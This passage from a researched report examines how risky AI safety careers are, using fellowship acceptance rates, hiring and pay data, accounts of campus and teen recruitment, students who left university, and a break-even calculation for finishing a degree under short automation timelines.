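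In *Career Information Intervention*, Gallen and Wasserman (2025) registered an experiment closer to a student's situation. They ask undergraduates at the University of California, Los Angeles, to read about the pros and cons of management consulting, with a recording to make the description more vivid. The students then report what they believe about consulting's work-life balance and how interested they are in the career. The experiment could easily and cheaply be adapted to AI safety, and would show whether a candid description changes students' interest, though not whether they act on it.

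### A trial that would answer the question

A decisive trial would begin with several thousand students who apply for an introductory AI safety course that doesn't have room for them all. Organisers would randomly offer some of them the usual course, some the same course with a candid account of job prospects and backup plans, and the rest an unrelated course. The offer should include the course's usual meetings and friendships, since a text alone would miss much of the influence. Independent researchers would then follow everyone for at least five years, including those who dropped out, and record who left university, who returned, and their jobs, income, debt, health, relationships and regrets. Unhappy people may ignore surveys, so the researchers could get enrolment data from university records, as the registered trial *Social Impact and College Major Choice* does for students' majors.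 Long follow-up is feasible. *Adapting to AI* (2026), a planned experiment that gives undergraduates information about AI and jobs, is due to run until 2036. If 1% of students would normally leave their degrees and the course doubled that to 2%, researchers would need about 2,300 students in each group, or roughly 7,000 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. One campus couldn't supply that many, but 80,000 Hours alone has received more applications for advice than that in a year. The comparison group would be promised the AI safety course after the five years, since taking it sooner would expose them to the same messages. Many of them would probably hear those messages from friends anyway.

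## Applications, job offers and pay

Until someone runs a trial like that, admissions and hiring records are the best guide to how risky an AI safety career is. They show how many people apply, how many get in and what those people earn. The most detailed records come from MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security), a research fellowship that pairs about 120 people at a time with around 100 mentors.

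### The odds at MATS

For the summer 2026 cohort, 2,203 people applied and 126 received offers, or 5.7%. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* gives the numbers in between:

| Stage | People | Share of applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 | 90.4% |
| Reached the final stage | 804 | 36.5% |
| Got a work test or interview | 519 | 23.6% |
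| Ranked by at least one mentor's team | 189 | 8.6% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 5.7% |

MATS used a language model to screen out applicants who clearly fell below a minimum standard and to score the rest. On the track for experimental research, which about three-quarters of applicants selected, research skills made up half of the score, technical ability 35% and soft skills 15%. This scoring eliminated 1,187 people, more than any other step. The remaining 804 applied to particular mentors, whose teams reviewed their applications. MATS made offers to two-thirds of the people the mentors ranked and put the other 63 on a waiting list.

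Applicants who selected policy and strategy were less likely to get an offer than those who selected experimental research (3.8% compared with 6.4%). Applicants could select several tracks, so the two groups overlap.

About 26% of the applicants had applied before. According to MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*, mentors ranked 15.2% of them, compared with 6.2% of first-timers. Reapplying may help, since people can gain experience between attempts and learn what a good application looks like. But people who came close last time are also the most likely to reapply, and the form had no question about how far they had got.

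Most people who apply to MATS don't apply again. One earlier cohort alone drew 1,454 applications, according to MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*, but only 569 of the summer 2026 applicants had applied before. Few applicants appear to be teenagers who have abandoned college. In the four cohorts before summer 2026, between 52% and 64% of applicants had a master's or doctoral level of education, and about 2% had not been to college. These categories don't show how many had left a degree unfinished.

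A rejection from MATS is fairly imprecise evidence of someone's ability. In an overview of its selection data, MATS (2026) called selection from applications "fundamentally noisy". Across three cohorts, fellows' applications explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in their mentors' later ratings. A coding test predicted who got in, but not how well they did afterwards. These comparisons cover only people good enough to be admitted, and the applications would probably predict more if MATS could also rate the people it rejected.

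Experienced researchers find it hard to spot talent too. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (Thomas-Walters, 2026) cites a senior researcher's assessments of 60 junior AI safety researchers. The two who later performed best had at first seemed "somewhat above average" and "below average". Applicants therefore learn little about their prospects from just missing a place, and a good deal more from failing the first screen at several programmes.

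Applying also takes time. In *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*, the blogger yeedrag (2025) recorded spending 22 hours on an unsuccessful application to an earlier MATS cohort: four on the general form, 13 on applications to particular mentors, two on a coding test and three on a work test. If each of the 2,203 summer applicants spent only four hours, together they spent about 8,800 hours, or 70 for every offer. That is a lot of wasted effort for the field, but one person can fit an application into a few weekends without leaving a job or a degree. Yeedrag also found that much of the text could be reused for other fellowships.

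In *Thoughts on interviewing candidates for AI safety*, a researcher from South Africa described planning to get into a fellowship, quit their job and sell everything in their flat, "hopefully in that order". Several fellowships rejected the researcher, who did not resign until the Monday after MATS accepted them.

### Fellowship places and jobs

MATS is one of more than 20 research fellowships. Kairos and Constellation expect these programmes to train 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2026. Their estimate combines public and private information with projections from data up to late 2024. Some of the programmes are part-time and unpaid, so fewer people than that can live on a fellowship.

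Many AI safety fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, according to unpublished research reported in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (Żurek, 2026). Some programmes are easier to enter. SPAR, a large research training programme run by Kairos, received 6,000 applications in a recent round, up from 2,400 six months earlier, and Kairos expected to accept well over 500, or more than 8%. Kairos noticed that many of the additional applications were weaker, though the number of strong ones had also risen.

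These rates make the path look harder than it is, because people apply to several programmes. If there are 2,250 places and every programme accepts 3% of applications, there are 75,000 applications. If each person applies to five programmes and nobody takes two places, 15% of the 15,000 applicants get in somewhere. The real number of applicants is unknown, and so is the share of people who seriously try for a fellowship and eventually get one, but that share is probably well above 3% and well below half.

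The next step, from fellowship to job, may be harder. AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026) counted 69 open jobs at eight AI safety organisations on June 17. Only 6%, about four jobs, were for beginners, a category broadly defined to include internships, fellowships and any post asking for two years' experience or less. Another 46% had explicitly senior titles. Only 11 of the adverts stated a minimum amount of experience, and the median minimum was four years.

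Comparing four jobs with 2,000 fellows overstates how many fellows will be unemployed, because the job count covers one day and eight employers, whereas fellows finish throughout the year and can work for companies, governments and universities. Some organisations also hire people they know without advertising, which helps fellows, who have met many people in the field, but makes it harder for everyone else. The number of fellows is still very large for the field's size. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) counted about 600 technical staff at AI safety organisations, and the fellowships now train several times as many people each year.

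Applicants to other organisations connected with effective altruism face similar odds. *Thank You For Your Time*, a study of people looking for such jobs, cites estimates that 47 to 124 people are rejected for each opening. An applicant's average chance is therefore between 0.8% and 2.1% per job.

### Unfilled jobs and rejected applicants

Employers nevertheless complain that they can't find people. For MATS, John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025, and their answers explain how a field can have too many applicants and too few staff at once. Senior researchers who can supervise others are the scarcest. Each can guide only a few beginners before the quality of supervision drops, so even a well-funded organisation has to look for people who need almost no supervision.

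Suppose an organisation can afford ten researchers but has only one senior person, who can supervise three beginners. Of its 300 applicants, two can work independently. It hires those two and three beginners, leaves five posts empty and rejects 295 people. Its director might then tell 80,000 Hours that talent is desperately short while the rejected applicants tell their friends that the field is full, and both would be describing the hiring round accurately.

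The shortage also changes what employers look for. They don't have months to spend correcting a bad choice, so they give the most weight to having worked with a candidate, or to a recommendation from a colleague they trust, and less to publications and degrees. A fellowship gives people a mentor who can recommend them, so missing out on one means losing a possible recommendation as well as three months of training. Some employers told Teichman that even three months is often too short to tell whether a person can work without close supervision.

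More fellowships won't fix this quickly, because they produce beginners and need senior people as mentors. Żurek found that many fellowships accept fewer people than they have room for, and thinks they may be losing good candidates for fairly random reasons. Teichman's interviewees expected demand for junior technical work to fall within two to five years as AI takes over more of it, which matters for a first-year student hoping to start out by running experiments for other people. Senior engineers already get much more out of AI coding tools than beginners do, because they can tell when the output is badly designed.

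Outside research, an advert for a programme manager or field-builder can attract hundreds of applications but only zero to five people who meet the core requirements, according to Kairos and Constellation. These requirements include general competence, a strong commitment to the mission and a good knowledge of AI safety. That knowledge is hard to acquire without already working in the field. The two organisations estimate that only five to ten generalists a year get field-building jobs through the existing routes.

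A reader who did similar work at a think tank covering dozens of subjects doubted the need for the last requirement. The reader argued that a good manager can learn a new field in two or three weeks, while management itself is much harder to teach. One of the post's writers replied that staff at small organisations make strategic decisions every week, and that newcomers can take months to learn enough to make them well. The writer accepted that larger organisations could use more outsiders. If the reader is right, this requirement is causing part of the field's shortage.

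Experienced people find it hard to enter AI safety. *New talent is coming to AI safety* reports on 13 professionals, with an average of 15 years' experience in areas such as law, technology and consulting, who called the move the most complicated career change they had made. The Lateral Workshop received more than 700 applications for a three-day programme for experienced people. Those who don't get into the field, though, usually stay in a profession they already have.

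### The argument over "we need more people"

Nick (February 2026) asked in *80,000 Hours says we need more people* why strong candidates struggle to find work in a field that is supposedly short of them. To him, every job on the 80,000 Hours board seemed to attract hundreds of applicants, many with elite credentials. He also asked why organisations didn't create more jobs if the problems were urgent and money was available. He suspected that only a few people would ever be paid to work on these problems directly and that everyone else would have to donate or volunteer, and he wanted someone to say so plainly if that was true.

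Conor Barnes, who manages the job board, gave two explanations. Applicants often have great credentials but lack the specific skills and knowledge of the field that a job requires. And a problem can need more people than the organisations working on it can manage, because hiring and coordinating staff is very difficult. He agreed that jobs at effective altruist organisations are very competitive, but added that there are many useful jobs elsewhere.

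Nick accepted much of this but thought it supported his point. He said an employer with 300 good applicants naturally chooses whoever can start fastest with the least help. During the COVID-19 pandemic, technology companies were so short of staff that they hired quickly and trained people who weren't a perfect fit. If management was the bottleneck, he asked, why wasn't more money going into middle managers and training?

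The pandemic comparison is weaker than it looks, since many of those companies laid off thousands of people soon afterwards. A small charity that doubled its staff in a year might also lay people off. But his question about managers is good and fits what employers told MATS.

Another commenter, Ebenezer Dukakis, compared the field to a restaurant that advertises its tacos all over the city and runs out after 50 customers. The advert is true, because the tacos are delicious, but people who drove across town will still be annoyed. He thought the restaurant could keep advertising but should say that it only has tacos for the first 50 customers.

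Ula Zarosa, who has worked for several effective altruist charities, doubted that anyone could give such a warning without putting off the rare people the charities need. Able people who underestimate themselves may indeed see a 2% acceptance rate and give up, while overconfident ones apply anyway. Employers can reduce this risk by publishing more than their acceptance rate. People can judge their chances much better if they know that an employer had 300 applicants, that 20 met the requirements, and what those 20 had done before. MATS's stage-by-stage figures are a good start.

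An applicant using the name Socrates explained why the odds of being hired matter. Socrates had small children, a demanding job, little time to look for another and no degree from a top college. If recent graduates of elite universities can fill all the posts, such a person has no reason to apply, and Socrates "would like to know that". A parent who believes that the field needs them could lose a lot by trying to join it.

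Barnes's reply shows that "we need more people" can be true, but not that it is a good guide for someone deciding whether to resign. 80,000 Hours warns readers about the competition, but it had to correct a very similar misunderstanding about "talent gaps" in 2018. Eight years later, it could reasonably put the number of applicants next to the appeal for more.

### What happens to fellows, and to everyone else

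People who get into a fellowship seem to do well afterwards, although the evidence is poor. Ryan Kidd, who helps run MATS, said while fundraising that 80% of alumni from before 2025 work on AI safety and 10% have founded an organisation or team in the field.

In MATS's 2024 alumni survey, 49% of respondents had a job or internship in AI alignment or control, and another 29% were doing independent research. The 49% is the better measure of job security, since independent researchers often depend on short grants. Only 72 people answered, 46% of those who had taken part in the first four programmes. The share of all participants with such jobs or internships could therefore be anywhere from 23%, if none of the non-respondents had one, to 77%, if all of them did. One respondent had been applying for AI safety positions for years and found short-term grants too stressful to continue with.

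Alumni chose whether to take part in MATS's 2025 survey, and MATS warns that successful ones were more likely to do so. The results are also inconsistent. The table shows that between 83% and 100% of respondents from each cohort work at an AI safety organisation, but the written summary gives the range as "50–80%+". Of the 106 people in the table, about 101 are counted as working at an AI safety organisation and 86 as working at a leading AI company, so at least 81 must be counted as both. A job on a company's safety team might fit both descriptions, but it seems unlikely that three-quarters of respondents have one. An error in how MATS sorted the answers seems more likely, and neither range is reliable enough to quote until MATS has checked.

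In *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Christopher Clay looked up 647 current and former fellows from nine programmes instead of surveying them, and estimated that about 80% of the alumni were still working on AI safety. The estimate was a quick judgement without a formal definition. It also missed anyone who hadn't listed the fellowship on LinkedIn, which may well include people who left the field disappointed.

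Clay also found that 11.1% had done another fellowship afterwards. The figure was 6.9% for MATS and 20.2% for ERA, a fellowship in Cambridge. One reader pointed out that a second fellowship can be a sensible way to finish a career change, since some people need six months rather than three. It can also mean that the first one didn't lead to a job. Alumni who move from one fellowship to another count as having stayed in AI safety, even if they have no job lined up afterwards.

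The larger gap in the evidence concerns rejected applicants. Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist, audited 17 AI safety talent programmes and found that none had published a follow-up of rejected applicants or any other comparison group. Only two gave the response rate for the surveys behind their claims. BlueDot Impact reported that 25% of its graduates found "impactful roles" within six months, but did not define such roles or explain how it calculated the figure.

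A programme may have a high success rate only because it picks people who would have succeeded anyway, and checking this requires a comparison group. In the 2024 survey, 30% of MATS alumni said they would have taken part without any stipend. Thomas-Walters argues that people this determined would have been the most likely to enter the field without the programme.

She proposes that programmes compare applicants who were narrowly accepted with those who were narrowly rejected, and look up where both groups are working 18 months later. The programmes already have the applicants' scores, and much of the career information is public. A single cohort is probably too small, so several programmes would have to pool their data. Kidd replied that MATS was "racing against time" and had little to gain from experiments that might send mentors weaker fellows. That is a reasonable objection to choosing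 fellows by lottery, but not to looking up people whom MATS has already rejected.

A record of where people work would leave out what they gave up, as 80,000 Hours' placement figures do. Programmes would also have to ask applicants whether they had left a job or course before they had an offer.

Rejection letters are one of the few records of how the field treats rejected applicants. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* (2026) collected letters from 20 organisations and found that nearly all encouraged people to apply again. Almost half mentioned BlueDot, which is little help to someone who has already taken its courses. Some letters were much better. MATS sent long, specific feedback on the work test to one applicant who had reached its third stage, and the training programme ML4Good had seven versions of its letter, depending on the applicant's background and the reason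 for rejection.

"Apply again" is good advice for someone who only just missed a place. The same article acknowledges that other applicants might not be a good fit even with more training. For them, reapplying could mean another year of false hope. An organisation that has scored 2,000 applications could tell each person roughly where they ranked, which would be unpleasant to read but more useful than general encouragement.

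### Pay and job security

The minority of applicants who succeed are paid enough to live on. MATS pays its autumn 2026 fellows $5,000 a month for ten weeks and covers housing, meals and travel, according to its call for applications. Constellation's *Astra Fellowship* pays $8,400 a month. *Anthropic Fellows Program for AI safety research* lists a stipend of $3,850 a week for four months, or about $67,000 in all. Kairos, a nonprofit, was advertising salaries of $105,000 to $145,000 for generalists and $140,000 to $195,000 for senior staff, with higher pay in expensive cities.

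| Position | Pay as a yearly rate |
|---|---|
| MATS fellow | $60,000, plus housing, meals and travel |
| Astra fellow | $101,000 |
| Anthropic fellow | $200,000 |
| Kairos generalist | $105,000–$145,000 (up to $200,000 in the San Francisco Bay Area) |
| Kairos senior staff | $140,000–$195,000 (up to $270,000 in the Bay Area) |

The yearly rates overstate what fellows earn, because nobody receives them for a full year. For example, a hypothetical software engineer on $150,000 who resigns to join MATS gives up about $29,000 in salary over ten weeks and receives a stipend of $11,500. The loss is roughly $17,000, less the value of the housing and food. Spending the next six months looking for work would cost the engineer far more, another $75,000 in salary. A new graduate without a job offer gives up no salary by joining.

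Work after a fellowship is often temporary as well. When MATS ran an extension for its early 2024 cohort, fellows needed their mentors' endorsement and usually a grant from an outside funder. MATS accepted 36 of the 50 who applied. In one group of 18 that it followed for five months after an extension, six were doing independent research, four were in doctoral programmes, three had jobs at established organisations and three were unemployed. The group is too small to give a reliable unemployment rate, but it shows that people can pass a very selective process twice and still have no job.

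Nonprofit salaries also depend on a few donors. Żurek thinks well over half of the philanthropic money in AI safety comes from Coefficient Giving. Its latest grant to Kairos is $50 million over two years. Kairos has grown from three people to 12 since January and is hiring for ten roles, so its staff are unlikely to lose their jobs soon. But if a major funder changed its priorities, many organisations would have to cut jobs at the same time, and the people laid off would compete for the same few openings.

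Whether a career in AI safety is riskier than an ordinary one depends on the alternative. Wilkins (2026) describes a technology publication that received more than 400 applications within 12 hours of advertising for a remote software engineer. One remote job can't represent the market for computing graduates, most of whom apply for many posts, but it does undermine the idea that anyone who turns down AI safety can get a secure software job. Those graduates also face the fall in demand for junior technical work that AI safety employers expect. The risk is greater for a student who would have to turn down an offer from a bank than for one with no other offers, who may give up very little.

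The financial comparison changes again at the leading AI companies, where staff can receive shares as well as a salary. Anthropic went public on November 19, 2026, at $83 a share, and the price rose 17% on the first day, the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). It fell below $83 within a week, according to Thomas Terrats in *Is Anthropic's IPO a boom or a bust?* (2026). By December 4 it was about 45% above the offer price, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026). At the December 4 price, 5,000 shares were worth about $600,000 on paper.

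Early employees took a career risk that has paid off extremely well, because they received their shares when the company was worth far less. A graduate who joins now gets shares at today's price and could easily lose money on them, so the early employees' gains are a poor guide to what a job starting in 2027 will pay.

### Working for an AI company

A job at Anthropic or Google DeepMind is one of the least personally risky choices in AI safety, because the salary is high and other employers recognise the name. It is also the choice that people who worry about AI disagree about most. Geoffrey Miller complained that 80,000 Hours had sent talented young people into these companies.

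Supporters of working at AI companies argue that the important decisions are made there. Staff have access to the strongest models before anyone else and can add safety measures to products that millions of people use. Teichman's interviewees at AI companies told MATS that adding safety measures to products can't be studied from outside. A safeguard has to reduce harmful answers without making the model worse at coding or following instructions, and engineers learn to manage that balance on real systems. One respondent to the 2024 alumni survey was pausing a doctorate to join Anthropic and hoped that the research would inform the company's safety policies. The respondent also gave savings and career capital as reasons.

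Such jobs are hard for outsiders to get. The companies tend to fill jobs on production systems from their existing engineers, although fellows have a better chance in safety research. Anthropic's fellowship is an unusually direct route, and more than 40% of its first cohort later joined the company full-time, according to *Anthropic Fellows Program for AI safety research*. Fellows get a well-paid trial with a good chance of a job at the end. It also means that an AI company is training some of the field's new researchers and hiring many of the best.

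Critics reply that these companies are creating the danger. A reader of Clay's study said the critical question was how many fellows now work for the companies, and in which roles. Clay roughly estimated that 4.5% of fellows, around 30 people, worked at leading AI companies outside the safety teams. If that is right, fellowships don't mainly supply staff for building more powerful AI. But the estimate leaves out people on safety teams, and not all critics accept that those people are making the world safer.

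Their doubt has some basis, because safety research can make a product more useful and so speed up the race. The usual example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models to give answers that people rate highly. It made chatbots better behaved and also much easier to sell. In the discussion of Thomas-Walters's audit, Kidd pointed to serious disagreement within the field about whether the method has helped or harmed safety. A new employee can't be confident about the effect of their own project if experts still disagree about a method that has been in use for years.

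Owning company shares makes it harder for safety researchers to judge their employer's decisions impartially. Suppose a researcher with $600,000 in shares comes to believe that the company should stop training larger models for a year. Saying so could reduce the value of the shares and put the researcher's job at risk. Most people in that position would still try to be honest, but they would have a strong incentive to find the arguments against a pause convincing. Promising to give the money away reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, since a donor who wants to fund malaria nets or AI safety research also wants the shares to go up.

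People outside the companies have a weaker version of the same conflict. Żurek predicted in the spring that Anthropic going public would bring more money into AI safety than the field was ready to manage. If employees and early investors donate much of their gains, nonprofits will depend partly on the share price of a company they are supposed to scrutinise. An independent researcher funded by those donations would have a lower salary and less job security than someone at Anthropic, but would still have some reason to hope that the company does well.

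Employees can limit the conflict by selling shares as soon as the rules allow and investing the money elsewhere, which also protects them if the price collapses. Before joining, they can also write down what would make them leave, such as the company abandoning a particular safety commitment, and give the list to a friend who doesn't work there. They also need enough savings to afford to leave. A young researcher with six months' living costs saved can resign on principle much more easily than one who has borrowed against shares to buy a house.

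## Campus recruitment, and people who left university or jobs

Half of the effective altruists in the 2024 survey had become involved by the age of 24, so universities are an obvious place to look for recruitment. 34th Street Magazine's *Saving Everyone, Everywhere, Across Space and Time* describes how Hazem Hassan, an engineering student due to graduate in 2029, arrived at the University of Pennsylvania keen to join its effective altruism club. He found nobody in the club's Slack channel and decided to revive the club himself.

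At the first general meeting, Hassan explained the movement with a comparison from 2013. Training a guide dog for one blind American cost about $40,000, while surgery to reverse the effects of trachoma, an eye disease, cost less than $20 in Africa. The price of one dog could keep 2,000 people from going blind. None of this is alarming, and a student who agrees with it can act by donating to a different charity.

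Students who stay interested can go on to a reading course, a conference, a call with a career adviser or a paid fellowship. AI tends to come up more as they get more involved. According to 34th Street Magazine, the movement now puts more effort into preventing extinction from AI than into any other cause. The magazine also says that university-aged members care about almost nothing else, which is probably too strong, since Rethink Priorities found little sign that AI appeals especially to the youngest members.

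AI did change, or at least unsettle, Hassan's own plans to start companies, donate the income and perhaps enter politics. While reading the movement's online forums, he came across a 2025 paper by the Penn professor Philip Tetlock, in which even sceptical superforecasters put a 7.6% chance on an AI catastrophe by 2100. A catastrophe meant either that AI killed more than half of humanity or that the world's average happiness score fell below four out of ten. Hassan described it to the magazine as a guessing game with numbers from one to 13, in which half of everybody dies if the numbers match. His description leaves out the second outcome.

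He then asked whether it would be worth changing careers to lower the odds from one in 13 to one in 13.1, and thought it obviously would be. Half of humanity is about 4 billion people, so that change would save roughly 2.3 million lives on average. But one student is very unlikely to bring it about alone. If it took 3,000 people, each would account for nearly 800 lives, which is still a lot for one career. The answer then depends on the odds that the work succeeds and that someone hires the student to do it, and neither is in Tetlock's paper. When the magazine interviewed him, Hassan was still considering the switch.

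### Members who recruit members

Hassan gave the standard argument for running a club, which is that an organiser who persuades several others to go into AI safety or give away 10% of their income multiplies the impact of doing so alone. When he asked for advice on the Effective Altruism Forum, someone replied that the group would be a "force multiplier" for producing "value-aligned, high-agency kids".

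The Centre for Effective Altruism gave money to the University of Toronto's effective altruism club and put its co-president, Crystal Lin, in touch with mentors, whom she found "proselytize-y". Officially, the club only introduced students to ideas, but Lin found it hard to do that without also telling them that they ought to choose their careers accordingly. She thought effective altruism was interesting, but she resigned because, she said, "I didn't enjoy how instrumental I felt."

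Hassan doesn't dispute that the club's purpose is to recruit, though he hopes it will also be fun. Other members told the magazine, more or less, that anything resembling indoctrination comes from an urgent need for young talent. If the danger is as large as they believe, recruiting people to work on it is reasonable, just as it's reasonable for medical schools to recruit. But an organiser who measures success by how many members change careers has little reason to tell a student that AI safety would suit them badly. Lin is partly complaining about this problem, which an urgent need for talent doesn't solve.

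Hassan had worked out a better test before he came to Penn. He gave up the college consulting service he ran as a teenager in Egypt because admissions are "a zero sum game." Each client who got in took someone else's place, so he did good only if his clients were better than the people they displaced. The same is true of recruiting students for fellowships that already turn most applicants away. At a university as selective as Penn, a club's best members may well be better than the applicants they displace, but most of its members probably aren't.

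The club's earlier organisers had all gone by 2024. Some had graduated, and others had taken a leave of absence "to do AI safety". The magazine doesn't give numbers for either group, and in a small club it could have been two or three people. Still, this is a documented case of several students in one group interrupting their degrees to work on AI safety. They took leave instead of withdrawing, which limits what they lose if the work doesn't last. Their departure also left the club with an empty Slack channel, and it stopped recruiting new people.

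Young people were making sacrifices for these ideas long before AI became a concern. Brian Berkey, now a professor at Penn's business school, read Singer's essay as an 18-year-old at New York University and "was just sort of gripped by it". For the rest of college he ate mostly cheap ramen and shaved as rarely as he could to have more to give away. He later finished a doctorate and still lives frugally. Singer's argument was at least as demanding as anything Hassan's members hear, but people could follow it without leaving university. A degree looks like an obstacle to people who believe in short AI timelines because they think they have little time to act.

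### Programmes for school pupils

Some students encounter these ideas before university. The Atlas Fellowship, a summer programme in Berkeley, aimed partly to introduce teenagers to effective altruism and related thinking. In 2022 it chose 100 people aged 13 to 19 from more than 4,000 applicants and offered them scholarships of up to $50,000 each. Coefficient Giving and the FTX Future Fund, Sam Bankman-Fried's foundation, provided the money.

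Evan Osgood, from Cincinnati, attended before his last year of school. Over 12 days he traded in a pretend economy based on paper clips, raced to get an Apple Watch to the highest point he could reach in three hours, and heard lectures on superintelligence and talks by AI safety researchers about their work. He left convinced that the problem was serious. He also learned that there were only about 100 such researchers in the world, few enough that "you could probably fit them all in this one house". That was a powerful thing to tell an able 17-year-old, though it would be less powerful now that the field employs a few thousand people and turns most applicants away.

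Osgood stayed in education and did well out of the kind of programme that worries critics most. He is studying engineering and business at Penn, where he expects to finish in 2028, and he researches attacks on language models with a professor there. He also handles data for a nonprofit that helps Ukrainian refugees.

Samuel Ratnam also went to Atlas, and to the Non-Trivial Fellowship, which gives school pupils scholarships of $2,000 to $10,000. He told 34th Street Magazine that Non-Trivial's worksheets feel as though they "indoctrinate you into an ideology", and that he later returned as a facilitator and tried to win over others in the same way. He now does alignment research and lives in a group house for people in AI safety. His account is good evidence of deliberate persuasion because he was glad to be persuaded and has no grievance. It also shows how a young person's work, friends and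 home can all come to depend on one set of beliefs, which would make it harder for them to change their mind.

A third Atlas fellow had a much worse time. The magazine used a pseudonym because she had already faced a backlash for criticising the movement. On the last night, she said, an instructor who had learned that she was a feminist took her away from the party to argue that biology might explain why men do better in rational pursuits. He set a timer on his phone and told her she could leave when it rang, "so there's no pressure to stay". When it rang, she was crying and still arguing. Two other men had challenged her beliefs during the fortnight. She has since kept her distance from effective altruists and now runs advocacy projects for minority students.

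Berkey responded that every social movement has some bad members, though he acknowledged that effective altruists have often failed to condemn such behaviour. Hassan thought the movement might be unusually prone to it, because members are supposed to hear out any idea, however fringe, if the speaker has evidence and argues in good faith. That norm may explain why the instructor felt entitled to start the conversation, but the two were not on equal terms, since he was staff and she was a teenager far from home.

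Defenders of the movement usually answer the charge of pressure by saying that adults can decide for themselves. That argument is much weaker for a programme that accepts 13-year-olds and pays them. Parents presumably had to agree, and no one in the article describes Atlas or Non-Trivial telling pupils to leave school. The programmes are more likely to influence pupils gradually, so that some arrive at university already convinced. Those students have less need of a campus group to persuade them, and may come mainly to find others who agree.

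### Leaving MIT

Alice Blair seems to have been such a student. She enrolled at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 2023, hoping to meet other people who wanted to make AI safe, and was apparently disappointed. In *MIT Student Drops Out Because She Says AGI Will Kill Everyone*, Landymore quotes what she told Forbes in August 2025: "I was concerned I might not be alive to graduate because of AGI." She thought a large majority of the ways AGI could arrive would lead to human extinction. By then she was working as a technical writer at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and had no plans to return to MIT.

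Blair's stated reason fits the critics' description as closely as any on record, but it's less clear who influenced her. She already cared about AI safety when she applied to MIT, so her concern can't have started there, and Landymore doesn't trace it further back. He also doesn't say whether she had the job before she left, which matters most for judging the risk she took. A student who leaves and then starts applying for jobs takes a much larger risk than one who leaves for a salaried writing job, which is an unusual choice but one she can probably recover from.

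The headline also made her sound surer than she was. She said she *might* not live to graduate, but in the headline AGI kills everyone before she can. A four-year degree begun in 2023 would end in mid-2027, which is close. Living past that date wouldn't prove her wrong, because she only called dying before graduation a possibility, and her high estimate of the danger didn't depend on that year.

### The argument from a short career

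Nikola Jurković, a Harvard alumnus who had been active in the university's AI safety club, gave Forbes a different reason for leaving college early. If AI is going to automate your career by the end of the decade, he said, "every year spent in college is one year subtracted from your short career". He guessed that AGI was about four years away and full automation of the economy five or six. His argument does not depend on AI killing people, and it also applies to careers outside AI safety, such as accounting.

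It's possible to work out how good a degree has to be to survive the argument. Suppose a student has three years of study left. Leaving now gives them all the working years until automation, and staying gives them three fewer, but each of those years may be worth more because of what they learned. The two choices are equally good when the degree multiplies the value of a working year by the figure in the last column:

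| Years until automation | Working years if they leave now | Working years if they finish | Multiplier needed to justify finishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| 6 | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| 10 | 10 | 7 | 1.4 |
| 40 | 40 | 37 | 1.1 |

On Jurković's dates, the degree has to at least double the value of each year's work to be worthwhile, which seems unlikely for most degrees. If automation is ten years away, the degree has to add about 40%, and many technical degrees might do that for someone who wants to do research. So the argument is sound if automation is five or six years away, but it weakens quickly if automation takes longer.

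It also assumes that the student starts useful work on the day they leave and does nothing useful before graduating. Both assumptions favour leaving. If the job search takes a year, the multiplier needed at six years drops from 2 to about 1.7. If a student like Osgood, who does research in the summers and part of each term, gets half as much done as a full-time researcher, it drops to 1.5. A working year without a degree may be worth nothing to employers who won't consider anyone without one.

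Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and a critic of the industry, told Forbes that AGI within five years was extremely unlikely because problems such as hallucinations and reasoning errors remained unsolved. He called claims to the contrary marketing hype. The five years aren't up, but his point about reasoning has held up poorly, because about a year later OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to a Millennium Prize problem. A student who dismissed Jurković's dates in 2025 on Marcus's authority has reason to reconsider them and to take a six-year horizon more seriously, though not to treat it as settled.

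### A career change without resigning

In *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026*, Emily Marais (2026), a freelance web designer and developer, recalls worrying in late 2025 about what AI was doing to web design. She guesses that this was why YouTube recommended the film about *AI 2027* from AI in Context, the 80,000 Hours channel. The film's account of existential risk gripped her immediately. She read more, "found myself in the EA funnel", and took an introductory course on effective altruism. By the end of the course she was sure that she wanted to work on AI safety, partly because she feared that a few people or systems would gain extreme power and keep it.

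The chain of influence is clearest in her case because she sets out each step herself. 80,000 Hours first influenced her but had little further part. Her two career advice calls were with other organisations, Probably Good and AI Safety Quest. Both told her that the field needed her skills and encouraged her to keep volunteering and take a course on AI safety.

She never gave up her commercial work, but for six months she treated it "like a side project" while she redesigned the events page of one AI safety organisation and rebuilt the whole website of another, both unpaid. People at a conference in London again told her that the field needed her skills, but by June 2026 she had some promising leads and no paid contract. At worst, she will have had half a year of reduced income and added some good work to her portfolio, so this isn't a high-risk path by any ordinary standard.

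Marais had heard "whispers of exploitation". In her account, people who are frightened about AI want to help, they have to work for free to get paid work later, and others expect them to make sacrifices for the cause. She didn't object to any of these alone, but thought that together they can lead to exploitation. The people who replied mostly agreed with her. One reader who works in public affairs thought that a real shortage of workers wouldn't require months of unpaid labour, and that the field sounded more like publishing, where too many people want too few jobs. Ben West, who was trying to hire generalists, shared Marais's doubts about the common advice to write in public, and preferred candidates to demonstrate the skill they'd be hired for.

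Karen Maria Alston, who was attempting the same move, wondered whether the field was selecting people who can afford long uncertainty instead of those who could contribute most. Marais thought this might be partly appropriate, since the jobs themselves depend on a small pool of donors and aren't very secure. That is a reasonable point, but employers could ask about tolerance for insecurity in an interview. People need savings as well as the right temperament to do unpaid work, and it's easier for the young, who are less likely to have children or a mortgage. Another reader complained that the field's hiring already suits recent graduates of elite universities best.

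Noah Birnbaum, the Chicago organiser who had doubts about sending students to 80,000 Hours, told Marais that he was helping to run a residency for people with skills like hers. Marais was pleased, and said she'd like more options that don't require moving away for months.

### Resigning from Anthropic

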